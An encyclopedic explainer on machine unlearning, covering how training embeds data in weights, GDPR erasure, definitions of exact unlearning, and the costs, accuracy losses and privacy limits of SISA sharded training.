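# Machine unlearning: sharded training and the question of whether unlearning can be audited

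## What it means for a trained model to forget data

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data no longer affect it. The data might be one patient's medical record, a copyrighted novel or a set of papers on dangerous viruses. Researchers call the data to be removed the "forget set" and the remaining data the "retain set". A developer can always train a new model on the retain set alone, but this is very expensive for a large model, so most research on unlearning looks for cheaper methods. Other researchers study how people outside the company could check that the model has forgotten the data.

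### How training puts data into the weights

Most of the models in question are neural networks: functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step the training program draws a minibatch, a small group of examples (32, say), and computes a loss for each one, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the right answer. It then computes the gradient of that loss, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if the weight grew. Moving the weights against the gradient lowers the loss. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, give the standard rule, which in simplified notation reads:

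w(t+1) = w(t) − η × [g(1) + g(2) + … + g(b)] / b

Here w(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, b is the number of examples in the minibatch, and g(i) is the gradient of the loss on example i, computed at w(t). The learning rate η is a small constant that sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, so over several epochs the same example enters the sum several times. Developers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. When training ends, the model runs on its weights alone, without the training data.

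So erasing a record from storage does nothing to the model. The file disappears from the disk and the weights stay as they were.

The developer also cannot simply subtract what the record contributed. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss on a training number x is (w − x)²/2, so the gradient is w − x. The model starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and trains on the number 4, then on the number 2. The 4 moves w from 0 to 2, and the 2 leaves it there because the gradient is zero. If the owner of the 4 then wants it removed, subtracting the step it caused gives w = 0, but training on the 2 alone from the same start gives w = 1. The results differ because the 4 also changed where the next step started, and therefore the size of that step. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence of each update on all earlier updates among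 the main reasons unlearning is hard. In a real network, the effect spreads across millions of weights or more and over many training steps.

How much of a particular record can be recovered from a trained model varies enormously. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted any probability above 0.1% as extraction. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, since a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books,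 but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost entirely. From the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the researchers got it to produce nearly the whole book. Deleting Meta's copy of Books3 would not remove the memorized text from the model.

Training also leaves fainter traces, which a statistical test called membership inference uses to judge whether a given example was in a model's training data. The test in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) relies on the fact that models often respond differently, for instance more confidently, to examples they were trained on. An attacker trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target, using data the attacker chose. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell the shadow models' outputs on training examples from their outputs on fresh ones, and applies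 that classifier to the target. Against models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services from 10,000 retail records, the test reached a median accuracy of 94% and 74% respectively, where guessing would score 50%. On hospital discharge records from Texas it exceeded 70%. Membership is itself sensitive there, because a record in the training set of a model for some disease suggests that the patient has the disease. The test works much less well on large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion weights to run one of the strongest known versions. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random training example above a random outside one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under typical conditions,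 with one pass over the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For one small model it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they halved the dataset and passed over it twice. A test this weak can come back negative on data that were in the training set.

### The right to erasure

Privacy law first motivated work on machine unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people a right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies, among other cases, when the organisation no longer needs the data for the original purpose, when the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains, or when the processing was unlawful. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal claims and some scientific research.

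Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) point out in *Forget Me Not?* that privacy statutes developed around discrete databases, where deleting data meant removing a row. Article 17 of the GDPR does not mention trained models. Machine-learning researchers often write as though it covered them, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe the question as very much open. They add that erasing a whole model at one person's request would probably stretch the article too far, because the model was also trained on thousands of other people's data.

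The European Data Protection Board works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal them. National authorities must therefore judge case by case whether a model counts as anonymous. If they find that a developer processed data unlawfully, they may order the erasure of that part of the dataset. If that is impossible, and the measure is proportionate, they may order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself. When judging proportionality, they may consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. Developers therefore have an interest in a method that costs less than retraining and still satisfies the authority.

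The term "machine unlearning" comes from *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), by Cao and Yang, and predates the GDPR. Work on "decremental learning" had addressed the same problem for one simpler kind of model more than a decade earlier. Cao and Yang called everything that a system computes from a record its "lineage", and observed that secure deletion from storage leaves the lineage largely untouched. They wanted systems to forget data partly for privacy and partly for security. If an attacker slips false examples into the training data of a malware detector, the detector is unsafe until it forgets them. Their third reason was that remembered data can annoy users. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and news about the show kept appearing on his phone even after he had deleted the search.

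Their solution was to rewrite the learning algorithm so that the model depends on the data only through a small number of sums. To forget an example, the system subtracts its terms from the sums and recomputes the model. For one detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. The method only works if the algorithm's choice of sums is fixed in advance. Gradient descent does not meet this condition, because it computes each gradient at weights that earlier examples have already shaped. The method therefore fails for deep neural networks, which take the most computation to retrain.

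### Exact unlearning

Bourtoule and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, set out a definition that does apply to neural networks. It has to allow for chance. Training involves random starting weights, a random order of minibatches and the unpredictable timing of parallel processors, so running the same program twice on the same data usually gives two different models. Each run is a draw from a distribution of possible models. In one case the developer trains on all the data and then unlearns the forget set. In the other the developer trains on the retain set only. The procedure unlearns exactly when the two cases have the same distribution:

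distribution of Unlearn(Train(all data), forget set) = distribution of Train(retain set)

Retraining from scratch trivially satisfies this definition. SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed, also satisfies it but takes less computation. It splits the data among separately trained models. Because the definition requires equality, it does not allow even a small leftover influence. Certified unlearning is a weaker standard that allows a difference up to a proven limit.

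The definition describes a procedure, so nobody can apply it to a single finished model. Each model is one draw from a distribution, and judging the distribution from one draw is like judging whether a die is fair from one roll. Bourtoule and colleagues accept this. They assume an honest service provider, who must still convince the user that the new model could have come from training without the user's data. The provider's evidence is the training algorithm, which guarantees the equality the definition requires if the provider implemented it correctly.

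They use three models to explain why an auditor cannot check for forgetting by comparing weights. Model A is trained on some dataset. When a new record arrives, the developer continues training from A's weights with the record added, which produces model B. The record's owner then withdraws it. No efficient method can compute how the record changed B's weights, so the developer cannot work backwards from B to A. If a checkpoint of A exists, the developer can restore it. Otherwise the developer must retrain from scratch on the original dataset, which produces model C. Models A and C are trained on identical data but will normally have different weights because training is random, so an auditor cannot tell from a difference in weights whether two models were trained on different data.

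Equal weights are no better as evidence. In the one-weight example, a minibatch containing 1 and 3 has an average gradient of w − 2, and so does one containing 0 and 4. Both produce the same step, so the resulting weight could have come from either pair. Thudi and colleagues later used this fact in a technique called forging, in which a developer replaces the minibatches in a training record with others that give nearly the same updates.

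### Three claims in one word

Since then the word "unlearned" has spread well beyond this definition, and a person who uses it may be claiming any of three things.

The claim closest to erasure law is that the developer did not use the data to produce the present weights. A company would make this claim to the person who asked for deletion or to the authority that enforces the request. Whether it is true depends on what happened during training, so the evidence has to come mainly from the procedure and its records.

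A different claim is that the model behaves as it would have if it had been trained without the forget set. Researchers make this claim mainly to other researchers, in papers on approximate unlearning, which edits a trained model instead of fully retraining it. In *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve the word for an exact or approximate match with a retrained model. They object to the common practice of scoring a method by how badly the model answers questions about the forget set. A retrained model may still get such questions partly right from its other training, so a model that refuses every question appears to have forgotten more by this measure, even though it resembles the retrained model less. Poor answers also don't show that the data's influence is gone. If a developer trains a model on someone else's worked solutions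 to mathematics problems and must later remove them, the model might fail on those problems but keep a general skill at mathematics that it gained from the solutions.

The claim that matters most for safety is that the model cannot do a certain thing, such as help someone build a biological weapon. AI developers make this claim to governments, customers and the public when they announce that they have removed hazardous knowledge, meaning information that could help someone cause serious harm. The claim may not involve a forget set. On WMDP, a widely used set of test questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, a method succeeds when the model's accuracy falls, and Yoon and colleagues classify this as suppressing a capability. Someone also has to decide how much to suppress, which could be only step-by-step instructions for a weapon or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. No definition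 based on training data settles that.

Each of these claims can be true without the other. A filter on a model's outputs may stop it from giving a dangerous answer while leaving the weights and their training history unchanged. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could remove every copyrighted image of Spiderman from the training data, retrain from scratch, and still have a model that produces pictures resembling him, because such models generalize beyond their training examples. Similarly, a developer can delete a particular paper on designing viruses because it is a single item in the dataset. Knowledge of how to synthesize a toxic molecule is harder to remove because it is not a single item, and a model may piece it together from many harmless-looking documents in the retain set.

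## How sharded training makes deletion cheaper

Retraining from scratch requires a full training run for each deletion request. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce this computation with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), in which the developer trains many models on separate parts of the data so that each record can influence only one of them. After a deletion, the developer retrains only that model, often repeating just the later part of its training. The developer has to choose SISA before training begins, so it can't help with a single model that has already learned from all the data.

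### How the training works

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on datasets including Purchase, which holds 250,000 shopping records. Suppose a company shuffles these records and splits them into 20 disjoint parts, called shards, of 12,500 records each. It then trains a separate model, called a constituent model, on each shard.

Large training runs often divide the data among many processors, but the processors pool their gradients, so every record affects weights that all of them share. In SISA, the constituent models don't exchange gradients or anything else. The code that Bourtoule and colleagues released shows this separation, since one script trains one shard and the user runs it once per shard.

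Within each shard, the company divides the records into R slices. Bourtoule and colleagues used 50 slices in their main tests, but five are easier to follow, with 2,500 records in each. In the first stage of training, the model starts from random weights and trains on slice 1 alone. The company saves a checkpoint, continues training on slices 1 and 2 together, saves another checkpoint, and so on until the fifth stage, which uses the whole shard.

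Because the early stages use less data, the company has to adjust the number of epochs. It trains for 2e/(R + 1) epochs in each stage, where e is the number it would use without slicing. For example, 15 epochs on a whole shard become 5 epochs in each of the five stages, and the model processes 187,500 examples either way. With this adjustment, Bourtoule and colleagues found that slicing did not harm accuracy. Storing the checkpoints takes disk space, but they point out that cloud storage cost a few cents per gigabyte per month at the time, while the cheapest GPU they found rented for 25 cents an hour.

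Slicing only makes sense for algorithms that can continue training from saved weights. A decision tree cannot, because new data may change its first split, and the developer then has to rebuild the tree. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that SISA without slices, which still shards the data, works for any machine-learning model.

To make a prediction, the company runs the input through all 20 models and combines their answers. The simplest rule is a majority vote. Another is to average the probabilities that the models give to each possible answer. The two rules can disagree. If two models give answer A a probability of 51% and a third gives answer B 95%, A wins the vote but B has the higher average, at 64%. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) applies SISA to models that estimate counts and sums over a database, and adds up the models' answers because a vote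 would be meaningless.

### One deletion from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks the company to delete a record that happens to be in slice 4 of shard 7.

1. The company looks up the record's shard and slice and removes the record from the stored data.
2. It discards model 7 and the checkpoints from stages 4 and 5, since the record helped to shape them.
3. It loads the checkpoint from stage 3. Training up to that point used only slices 1 to 3.
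4. It repeats stage 4 on the 9,999 remaining records of the first four slices, saves a checkpoint, and repeats stage 5 on the 12,499 remaining records of the shard.
5. It puts the new model 7 into service alongside the other 19 models, which stay as they were.

Retraining even one model may interrupt a service that customers are using. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that postpones the retraining and uses the stage 3 checkpoint in the meantime. The unlearning is still exact, but the model has learned from 7,500 records instead of 12,499, and further deletions push it back to earlier checkpoints. A deletion from slice 1 leaves the shard with no usable weights.

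The number of deletion requests such a company can handle before its system fails can be estimated with basic probability. With 5 shards of 4 slices there are 20 slices, and the system fails completely once deletions have hit the first slice of every shard. The first random request has a 5 in 20 chance of hitting one of these slices. After one has been hit, the chance of hitting a new one is 4 in 20, then 3 in 20, and so on, which gives an average of about 46 requests before failure. In an experiment of this size on small images, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that SISA had no working models left after about 40 requests. Their own method delays the failure by training several versions of each model in advance, each with the slices in a different order, so that a single deletion rarely makes all of them unusable.

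### Why the result is exact

Unlearning with SISA is exact if the company's 20 models after the deletion have the same distribution as 20 models trained from scratch, also with SISA, on the retain set.

The 19 other models and the stage 3 checkpoint were trained without the deleted record, and all training after that checkpoint used only the retain set. If the company assigned each record to a shard and slice at random, independently of the others, retraining from scratch would split the remaining records with the same probabilities. The models produced by deletion therefore have the same distribution as models retrained from scratch. The company doesn't need to work out how the record changed the weights, because it discards all the weights that the record could have changed. The argument therefore works for neural networks, unlike Cao and Yang's method of subtracting from sums.

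The argument depends on isolating each model from the other shards. *IDSISA* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this isolation to recover some of the accuracy that small shards lose. When a model needs retraining, it is trained partly on its own shard and partly to match the outputs of models that the deletion did not affect. Suppose model 7 is trained on model 3's outputs in this way, and a month later someone deletes a record from shard 3. Retraining model 3 is no longer enough, because the record also influenced model 7 through those outputs. S K and colleagues therefore keep a graph of which models were trained on which others' outputs, and retrain every model that the record could have influenced, directly or through a chain of other models. In the worst case, they must retrain all of them. They prove that the deleted record plays no part in computing the new weights, but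 they do not claim that those weights have the same distribution as after plain retraining.

Training models on separate shards makes deletion easier, but it also prevents them from learning from each other's data. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a compromise for language models in which all sources share some neurons and the developer can switch off others for a particular source.

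The rule that combines the models' answers must not reintroduce the deleted data either. A majority vote or an average is safe because it is fixed in advance. Bourtoule and colleagues also tried a "controller", an extra model that learns which constituent model to rely on for which inputs. If the company trains the controller on customers' records, it has to retrain the controller whenever one of those customers asks for deletion. The researchers found that the gain in accuracy was too small to justify this. Using public training data would not fully solve the problem, because the controller would still be fitted to the performance of a model trained on the deleted record. The company would have to refit it after every deletion to keep the guarantee.

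Exactness also requires that deletion requests not depend on the models the company has published. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) gives a toy example of what happens otherwise. A dataset contains every record twice, and the company splits it at random into three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the correct label for records it has seen and a blank for all others. For about two thirds of the records, the two copies land in different shards, so two of the three models return the correct label and the ensemble's majority vote is correct. Suppose people then request the deletion of exactly the records that the ensemble gets right. Both copies of every remaining record are in the same shard, so two of the three models return a blank and the ensemble gets every remaining record wrong. If the company retrained from scratch, it would split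 the remaining data at random again, and the new ensemble would get about two thirds of the records right.

Something like this could happen in practice, for example if researchers publish an attack that exposes certain people's data and those people then ask for deletion. Gupta and colleagues also broke the guarantee for neural networks on three image datasets, when the company publishes its constituent models. They guessed that each image belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. Adding noise can hide how the company split the data, and modest amounts stopped their attack. But they concede that their mathematical guarantee for this defence is too weak to be useful in most realistic settings.

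### What one deletion costs

Bourtoule and colleagues measure the work of a deletion by the number of records on which the company has to train again. They checked on three datasets that training time grows in proportion to this number. The timings in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) suggest that the relationship is only roughly proportional. Going from 5 shards to 200 makes each shard 40 times smaller, but retraining one shard became about 5 times faster on a set of census records and about 130 times faster on a set of forest records.

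Without slicing, deleting one record from a dataset of N records split into S equal shards requires retraining on N/S − 1 records. For the Purchase dataset with 20 shards, that is 12,499 records, compared with 249,999 for retraining the whole model. Sharding therefore cuts the number of records retrained for a single deletion by a factor of about S.

What slicing adds depends on where the deleted record is. If it is in slice r, the company repeats stages r to R, which make up this share of the shard's training:

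1 − r(r − 1) / [R(R + 1)]

With five slices the shares are as follows.

| Slice containing the deleted record | Share of the shard's training to repeat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 33% |

If the record is equally likely to be in any slice, the average share is

2/3 + 1/(3R)

This share is 73% for five slices and 67.3% for 50. It never falls below two thirds, so slicing reduces the computation for an average deletion by at most a third. With many slices, the company repeats only about half of the stages on average, but it saves less than half of the computation because the later stages use the most data and every deletion requires repeating the last one. Going beyond about 20 slices saves almost nothing more.

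In the best case, the record is in the last slice and the company repeats only the last stage, which is 2/(R + 1) of the shard's training. Slicing then reduces the retraining by a factor of (R + 1)/2, and sharding and slicing together reduce it by a factor of (R + 1)S/2. With 20 shards and 50 slices, that factor is 510, but only one deletion in 50 involves a record in the last slice. On average, a deletion takes about 30 times less training than full retraining. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn*, a blog post about the method by Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot (2020), gives 1.5 times the number of shards as the reduction "at best", but that is the limit of the average reduction.

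A company could reduce retraining even further by training one model on a single shard and ignoring the rest of the data. Only one request in 20 would then affect the model, so the average request would require retraining on about 625 records instead of 12,499. Bourtoule and colleagues used this as a baseline, and it was less accurate than SISA. The company keeps the other 19 shards for accuracy, even though they increase the amount of retraining. SISA can also be less accurate than one model trained on all the data, by an amount that depends heavily on the task.

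### What many deletions cost

The company can process deletion requests as they arrive or in batches. Bourtoule and colleagues analyse both cases, assuming that each request is equally likely to fall in any shard.

If the company processes K requests one at a time, the expected total number of records to retrain on, without slicing, is

(N/S + 1/(2S) − 1) × K − K²/(2S)

The main term, K × N/S, counts the records in one shard for each request. The rest is a small correction for shards shrinking as people delete records. For eight deletions from Purchase, SISA retrains on a total of about 99,991 records. Retraining the whole model after each request would take almost 2 million, still 20 times as many.

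For a batch, the expected number is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

Each request has probability 1 − 1/S of not affecting a given shard, so the probability that none of the K requests affects it is (1 − 1/S)^K. The rest of the formula gives the expected number of records in the affected shards, minus the K deleted records.

With eight deletion requests and 20 shards, each shard has a 66% chance of needing no retraining. The company retrains 6.7 shards on average, or about 84,137 records. Retraining the whole model once for the batch would take 249,992 records, so SISA's advantage shrinks from a factor of 20 to a factor of 3. Batching still reduces SISA's retraining from the 99,991 records needed to process the requests separately, but it helps full retraining much more by replacing eight runs with one.

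Slicing recovers some of the advantage. Under the same assumptions, 50 slices reduce retraining for the eight deletions by a factor of about 4.2. Bourtoule and colleagues report a factor of 4.63 for these deletions, and 2.45 for 18 deletions from SVHN, a set of about 600,000 images of house numbers.

With 60 requests in the batch, each shard has a 4.6% chance of needing no retraining, so on average fewer than one of the 20 shards is spared. The company retrains on about 238,422 records, against 249,940 for the whole model, and saves less than 5%. The share of shards spared is close to 5% whenever there are three times as many requests as shards, unless there are very few shards. This explains why Bourtoule and colleagues say that SISA saves time only while K is below 3S. Slicing also saves less in large batches, because the company must restart each shard from the earliest slice that contains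 a deleted record. With 50 slices, a second deletion in the same shard raises the average share of its training that must be repeated from 67% to 84%.

The company could avoid large batches by handling the 60 requests one by one, but it would then retrain on about 750,000 records in total, as many as in three full training runs. With 20 shards, one-by-one processing takes more computation than a single full retraining after about 20 requests, so a company that can wait would do better to retrain everything once. Much of SISA's value therefore depends on how quickly the company has to act, and the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay".

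Bourtoule and colleagues argue that deletion requests are rare enough for their method to be useful. They cite Google's experience with the right to be forgotten, which suggests requests for about one record in a million. But the limit of 3S requests depends on the number of shards, not the size of the dataset. At one in a million, a dataset of a billion records would receive about 1,000 requests, and a single batch of that size would affect all 20 shards. A larger dataset can be split into more shards of the same size, but the company then has more models to train and maintain, a trade-off that *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes as fundamental to the method. The company also has to run every model for each prediction.

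### Grouping the data that people are likely to delete

If a company knows which people are more likely to ask for deletion, it can reduce retraining by grouping them in a few shards. Suppose all the requests for the Purchase dataset come from one tenth of the customers. A random split into 20 shards puts some of these customers in every shard, so after 60 requests the company has to retrain almost all the models, on about 238,000 records. If it instead puts this tenth into two of the shards, it has to retrain at most two models for the same 60 requests, on fewer than 25,000 records.

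Bourtoule and colleagues describe distribution-aware sharding, which groups records by how likely they are to be deleted. They assume the company knows each record's probability of deletion and that these probabilities stay roughly constant. Their algorithm sorts the records from least to most likely to be deleted and adds them to a shard in that order. When the shard's expected number of deletion requests reaches a fixed limit, the algorithm starts a new shard. Records unlikely to be deleted end up in a few large shards, and those likely to be deleted end up in small ones.

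They tried it on SVHN, with images that they assigned to three imaginary countries:

| Country | Share of the data | Probability that a given record's owner requests deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.17% | 3 in a million |
| 2 | 10.01% | 30 in a million |
| 3 | 12.82% | 6 in a million |

The algorithm produced 19 shards. The combined models were 94.4% accurate, compared with 95.7% for uniform sharding. Bourtoule and colleagues report that the expected number of records to retrain on fell.

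Their own cost model does not predict that fall. The algorithm gives every shard the same expected number of requests, so a request is equally likely to hit any of the 19 shards and requires retraining on N/19 points on average, the same as with 19 equal shards. The algorithm does change how much retraining each request needs. Country 2 has a tenth of the data but makes about half of the requests, and its shards each hold only about 1% of the data. Nearly half of all requests therefore need about a fifth as much retraining as under uniform sharding. Most requests from country 1 need about twice as much, because its shards each hold almost 11% of the data.

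A less extreme division would also lower the average. With 11 shards for country 1, 5 for country 2 and 3 for country 3, the same calculation gives an average of 4.2% of the data to retrain on per request, compared with 5.3% for either of the other two divisions. Knowing who is likely to request deletion can therefore reduce the average amount of retraining for a single request, but equalizing the expected number of requests per shard doesn't achieve this.

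Knowing the probabilities of deletion can also help with slices. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) describes one strategy for shards and another for slices, in which the company puts the records that people are most likely to delete in the last slice, where a deletion requires the least retraining. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues give an example with three slices whose chances of receiving the next deletion are 50%, 40% and 10%. If the company trains on them in that order, it repeats 88% of the shard's training on average. In the reverse order, it repeats 68%. The strategy requires no extra computation and keeps the shards the same size.

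Companies often won't have these probabilities. S K and colleagues instead group similar records, because they expect that people tend to delete related data together. When they removed all the large carnivores from a set of images with 100 classes, they had to retrain 7 of 10 shards, where random sharding would have required all 10. When they removed 500 images spread evenly over all the classes of a simpler set, they still had to retrain 8 of 10. Across five tests, a deletion with their full method took between 6.4% less and 6.7% more time than with ordinary SISA, so the grouping made little practical difference. A developer who wanted to be able to remove hazardous documents later would be better off if it could identify them before training.

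Bourtoule and colleagues warn that distribution-aware sharding could also make a model's predictions less fair. They expect that people the model is biased against may be more likely to withdraw their data, and this kind of sharding would put those people's records into small shards.

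## What exact deletion costs and what it leaves exposed

### The original experiments

In their main tests, Bourtoule and colleagues split each dataset into 20 shards of 50 slices and deleted about three records in every 100,000 in a single batch. They then compared the amount of retraining this required with training from scratch on the retain set. The easiest task was sorting the Purchase shopping records into two classes, which a two-layer network can do. The hardest was sorting ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 categories, for which they used a 50-layer network. Mini-ImageNet contains a tenth of those photographs.

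| Dataset | Classes | Deletions | Retraining reduced by a factor of | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 2 | 8 | 4.63 | under 2 |
| SVHN | 10 | 18 | 2.45 | under 2 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 4 | 8.01 | 16.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 39 | 1.36 | 19.45 |

The number of deletions, rather than the difficulty of the task, explains almost all of why SISA saves so little on ImageNet. The researchers deleted the same share of every dataset, so the largest one had the most deletions across the same 20 shards. With 39 deletions, a shard has only a 14% chance of containing none of the deleted points. The formulas for retraining with shards and slices, which don't include task difficulty, predict savings by factors of about 4.2, 2.2, 7.9 and 1.4 for the four rows. At Google's rate of one request in a million, ImageNet would get about one deletion, and SISA would cut the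 retraining roughly thirtyfold.

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. The ImageNet figure is for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. A single network trained on all the photographs reached 92.87%, so losing 19.45 points raises the share of photographs the system gets wrong from about 7% to about 27%. On average, the loss on ImageNet was 16.14 points when the constituent models voted and 11.77 when Bourtoule and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities. Voting discards each model's second and third choices, which matter more when there are 1,000 categories. On Purchase and SVHN, the two methods did about equally well.

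### Why small shards make weak models

Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell along with the number of examples per class in each shard, and they explain the loss of accuracy this way. The results on these datasets fit that explanation. With 20 shards, each Purchase model gets about 6,250 records per class and each SVHN model about 3,000 images per class, but each ImageNet model gets only about 64. Mini-ImageNet has a tenth of ImageNet's images and a tenth of its classes, so its models also get about 64 images per class, and sharding reduced accuracy nearly as much as it did on ImageNet.

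A large network can memorize 64 photographs of a category, including accidental details such as the background, and still do badly on new ones. Combining 20 such models cancels some of their mistakes, but only those they don't share. The models all have the same design and training settings, so they probably share many mistakes.

The number of shards a developer can use without losing much accuracy varies by task. Bourtoule and colleagues lost more than 5 points of accuracy even on their simple tasks with more than 20 shards. Other tasks can be split into far more shards with little loss. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, a classifier of census records was 83.3% accurate with either 5 or 50 shards and 81.9% with 200. A classifier that judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive went from 80.7% with 5 shards to 78.6% with 200. Both tasks have only two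 classes. S K and colleagues let constituent models learn from each other's outputs and recovered up to half of the accuracy that one type of image network loses under isolated retraining.

### Starting from a shared base model

Bourtoule and colleagues also reduced the loss with transfer learning. Every constituent model starts from the same base model, pretrained on public data, and then trains on its own shard. The base model already detects edges, textures and shapes, so each constituent only has to learn the new classes from its shard.

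In their test, the base model had been trained on ImageNet, and the new task was CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images in 100 classes. With 10 shards, the ensemble's top-1 accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower than that of a single model trained from the same base on all the CIFAR-100 images. The gap in top-5 accuracy was under 1 point. The 19-point loss was on ImageNet with twice as many shards, so we can't tell from this result how much of that loss a base model would recover.

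Starting from a pretrained base model limits the guarantee to the data used afterward. The ImageNet photographs shaped the starting weights of all 10 constituent models. If someone in one of those photographs asks for deletion, the company has to retrain the base model and then every shard, so SISA saves no retraining. This problem remains even if the base model uses only public data, since public photographs show real people too.

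### Rare classes and whole classes

Unlearning can be exact even if sharding makes the system worse for some people, because an ensemble retrained without the forget set would be equally bad for them.

Sharding can leave a model with few or no examples of a rare class. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 scans, of which 20 show a rare tumour, splits them at random into 20 shards, and trains a model on each. Each shard has a 36% chance of getting none of the 20 tumour scans, so about seven of the models can't learn to recognize the tumour. Most of the others get one or two examples, whereas a single model trained on all the data would get 20. If one of these patients withdraws, another model may lose its only example. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because only one scan in 5,000 shows the tumour. Putting all 20 scans in the same shard wouldn't help, because the 19 other models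 would outvote the one trained on them.

To delete a whole class under standard SISA, the company has to retrain everything, because SISA spreads each class evenly and the first slice of every shard includes some of its records. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) therefore assigns different classes to different slices. The saving then depends on whether the unwanted class is in a late slice.

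### Requests that depend on the model

Gupta and colleagues used a lookup-table example to show that SISA is no longer exact when people choose what to delete based on the published model, because SISA keeps its original random split of the data.

The attack on neural networks tested whether the models for the targeted shards were now less accurate on average than the others. After full retraining, this would happen half the time, because a new random split treats all shards alike. With SISA, the frequency was clearly different from one half.

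A company could rule out such requests by accepting no deletion requests after it releases a model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a company that collects requests before releasing a model's weights to the public, and unlearns all the requested data together. These requests cannot depend on the final model, so they meet SISA's requirement. But the released model then reproduces the personal information of a man called Bob, who can no longer ask for its deletion. If the company kept accepting requests after release, Bob could make one, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

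Gupta and colleagues' remedy uses differential privacy, which adds noise so that changing any one input barely changes the probability of any output. The input is usually a person's record, but here it is the random choice behind each shard, which the noise is meant to hide. The company publishes only noisy combined predictions, and each one uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. When the budget runs out, the company retrains everything on a new random split. The shards also have to be independent, so each record enters each of the k shards with probability 1/k. With 20 shards, about 36% of the records end up in none of them.

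This gives a guarantee of the following form, for any set E of possible outcomes:

Pr(unlearned models in E) ≤ e^α × Pr(retrained models in E) + β

The inequality holds except with a small probability γ. Exact unlearning would mean α = β = γ = 0, so even at its best the remedy provides certified rather than exact unlearning. Leaving out constant factors and some small terms, the theorem gives α = ε²k and β = γ = e^(−ε²k/2), where a smaller ε means more noise. Increasing ε²k therefore lowers β and γ but raises α. To bring β and γ down to 1%, the company needs ε²k to be about 9.2, and e^α is then 10,000. The guarantee would allow some outcomes to be 10,000 times as likely as under retraining, which makes it too weak for most realistic uses.

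Full retraining avoids the problem with the split, since it makes all its random choices after the request. But it can still leave a trace of a deleted record if that record influenced other people's requests. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) raised this problem, and *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a public noticeboard. Someone deletes Alice's message, then deletes Bob's if Alice's mentioned him or Charlie's if it didn't. Anyone who knows this rule can tell from the remaining messages whether Alice mentioned Bob.

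### What a deletion reveals

Deleting a record can also reveal information about it. If a company publishes its total salary bill before and after removing Alice's data, the difference is her salary. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) applies the same idea to trained models, comparing their outputs before and after a deletion to judge whether a given record was in the training data. SISA with five shards gave some protection against this, probably because the ensemble averages five models and the record had influenced only one of them. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that other people's records can also reveal information about a deleted one. For example, a brother's genetic data reveal a lot about his sister's.

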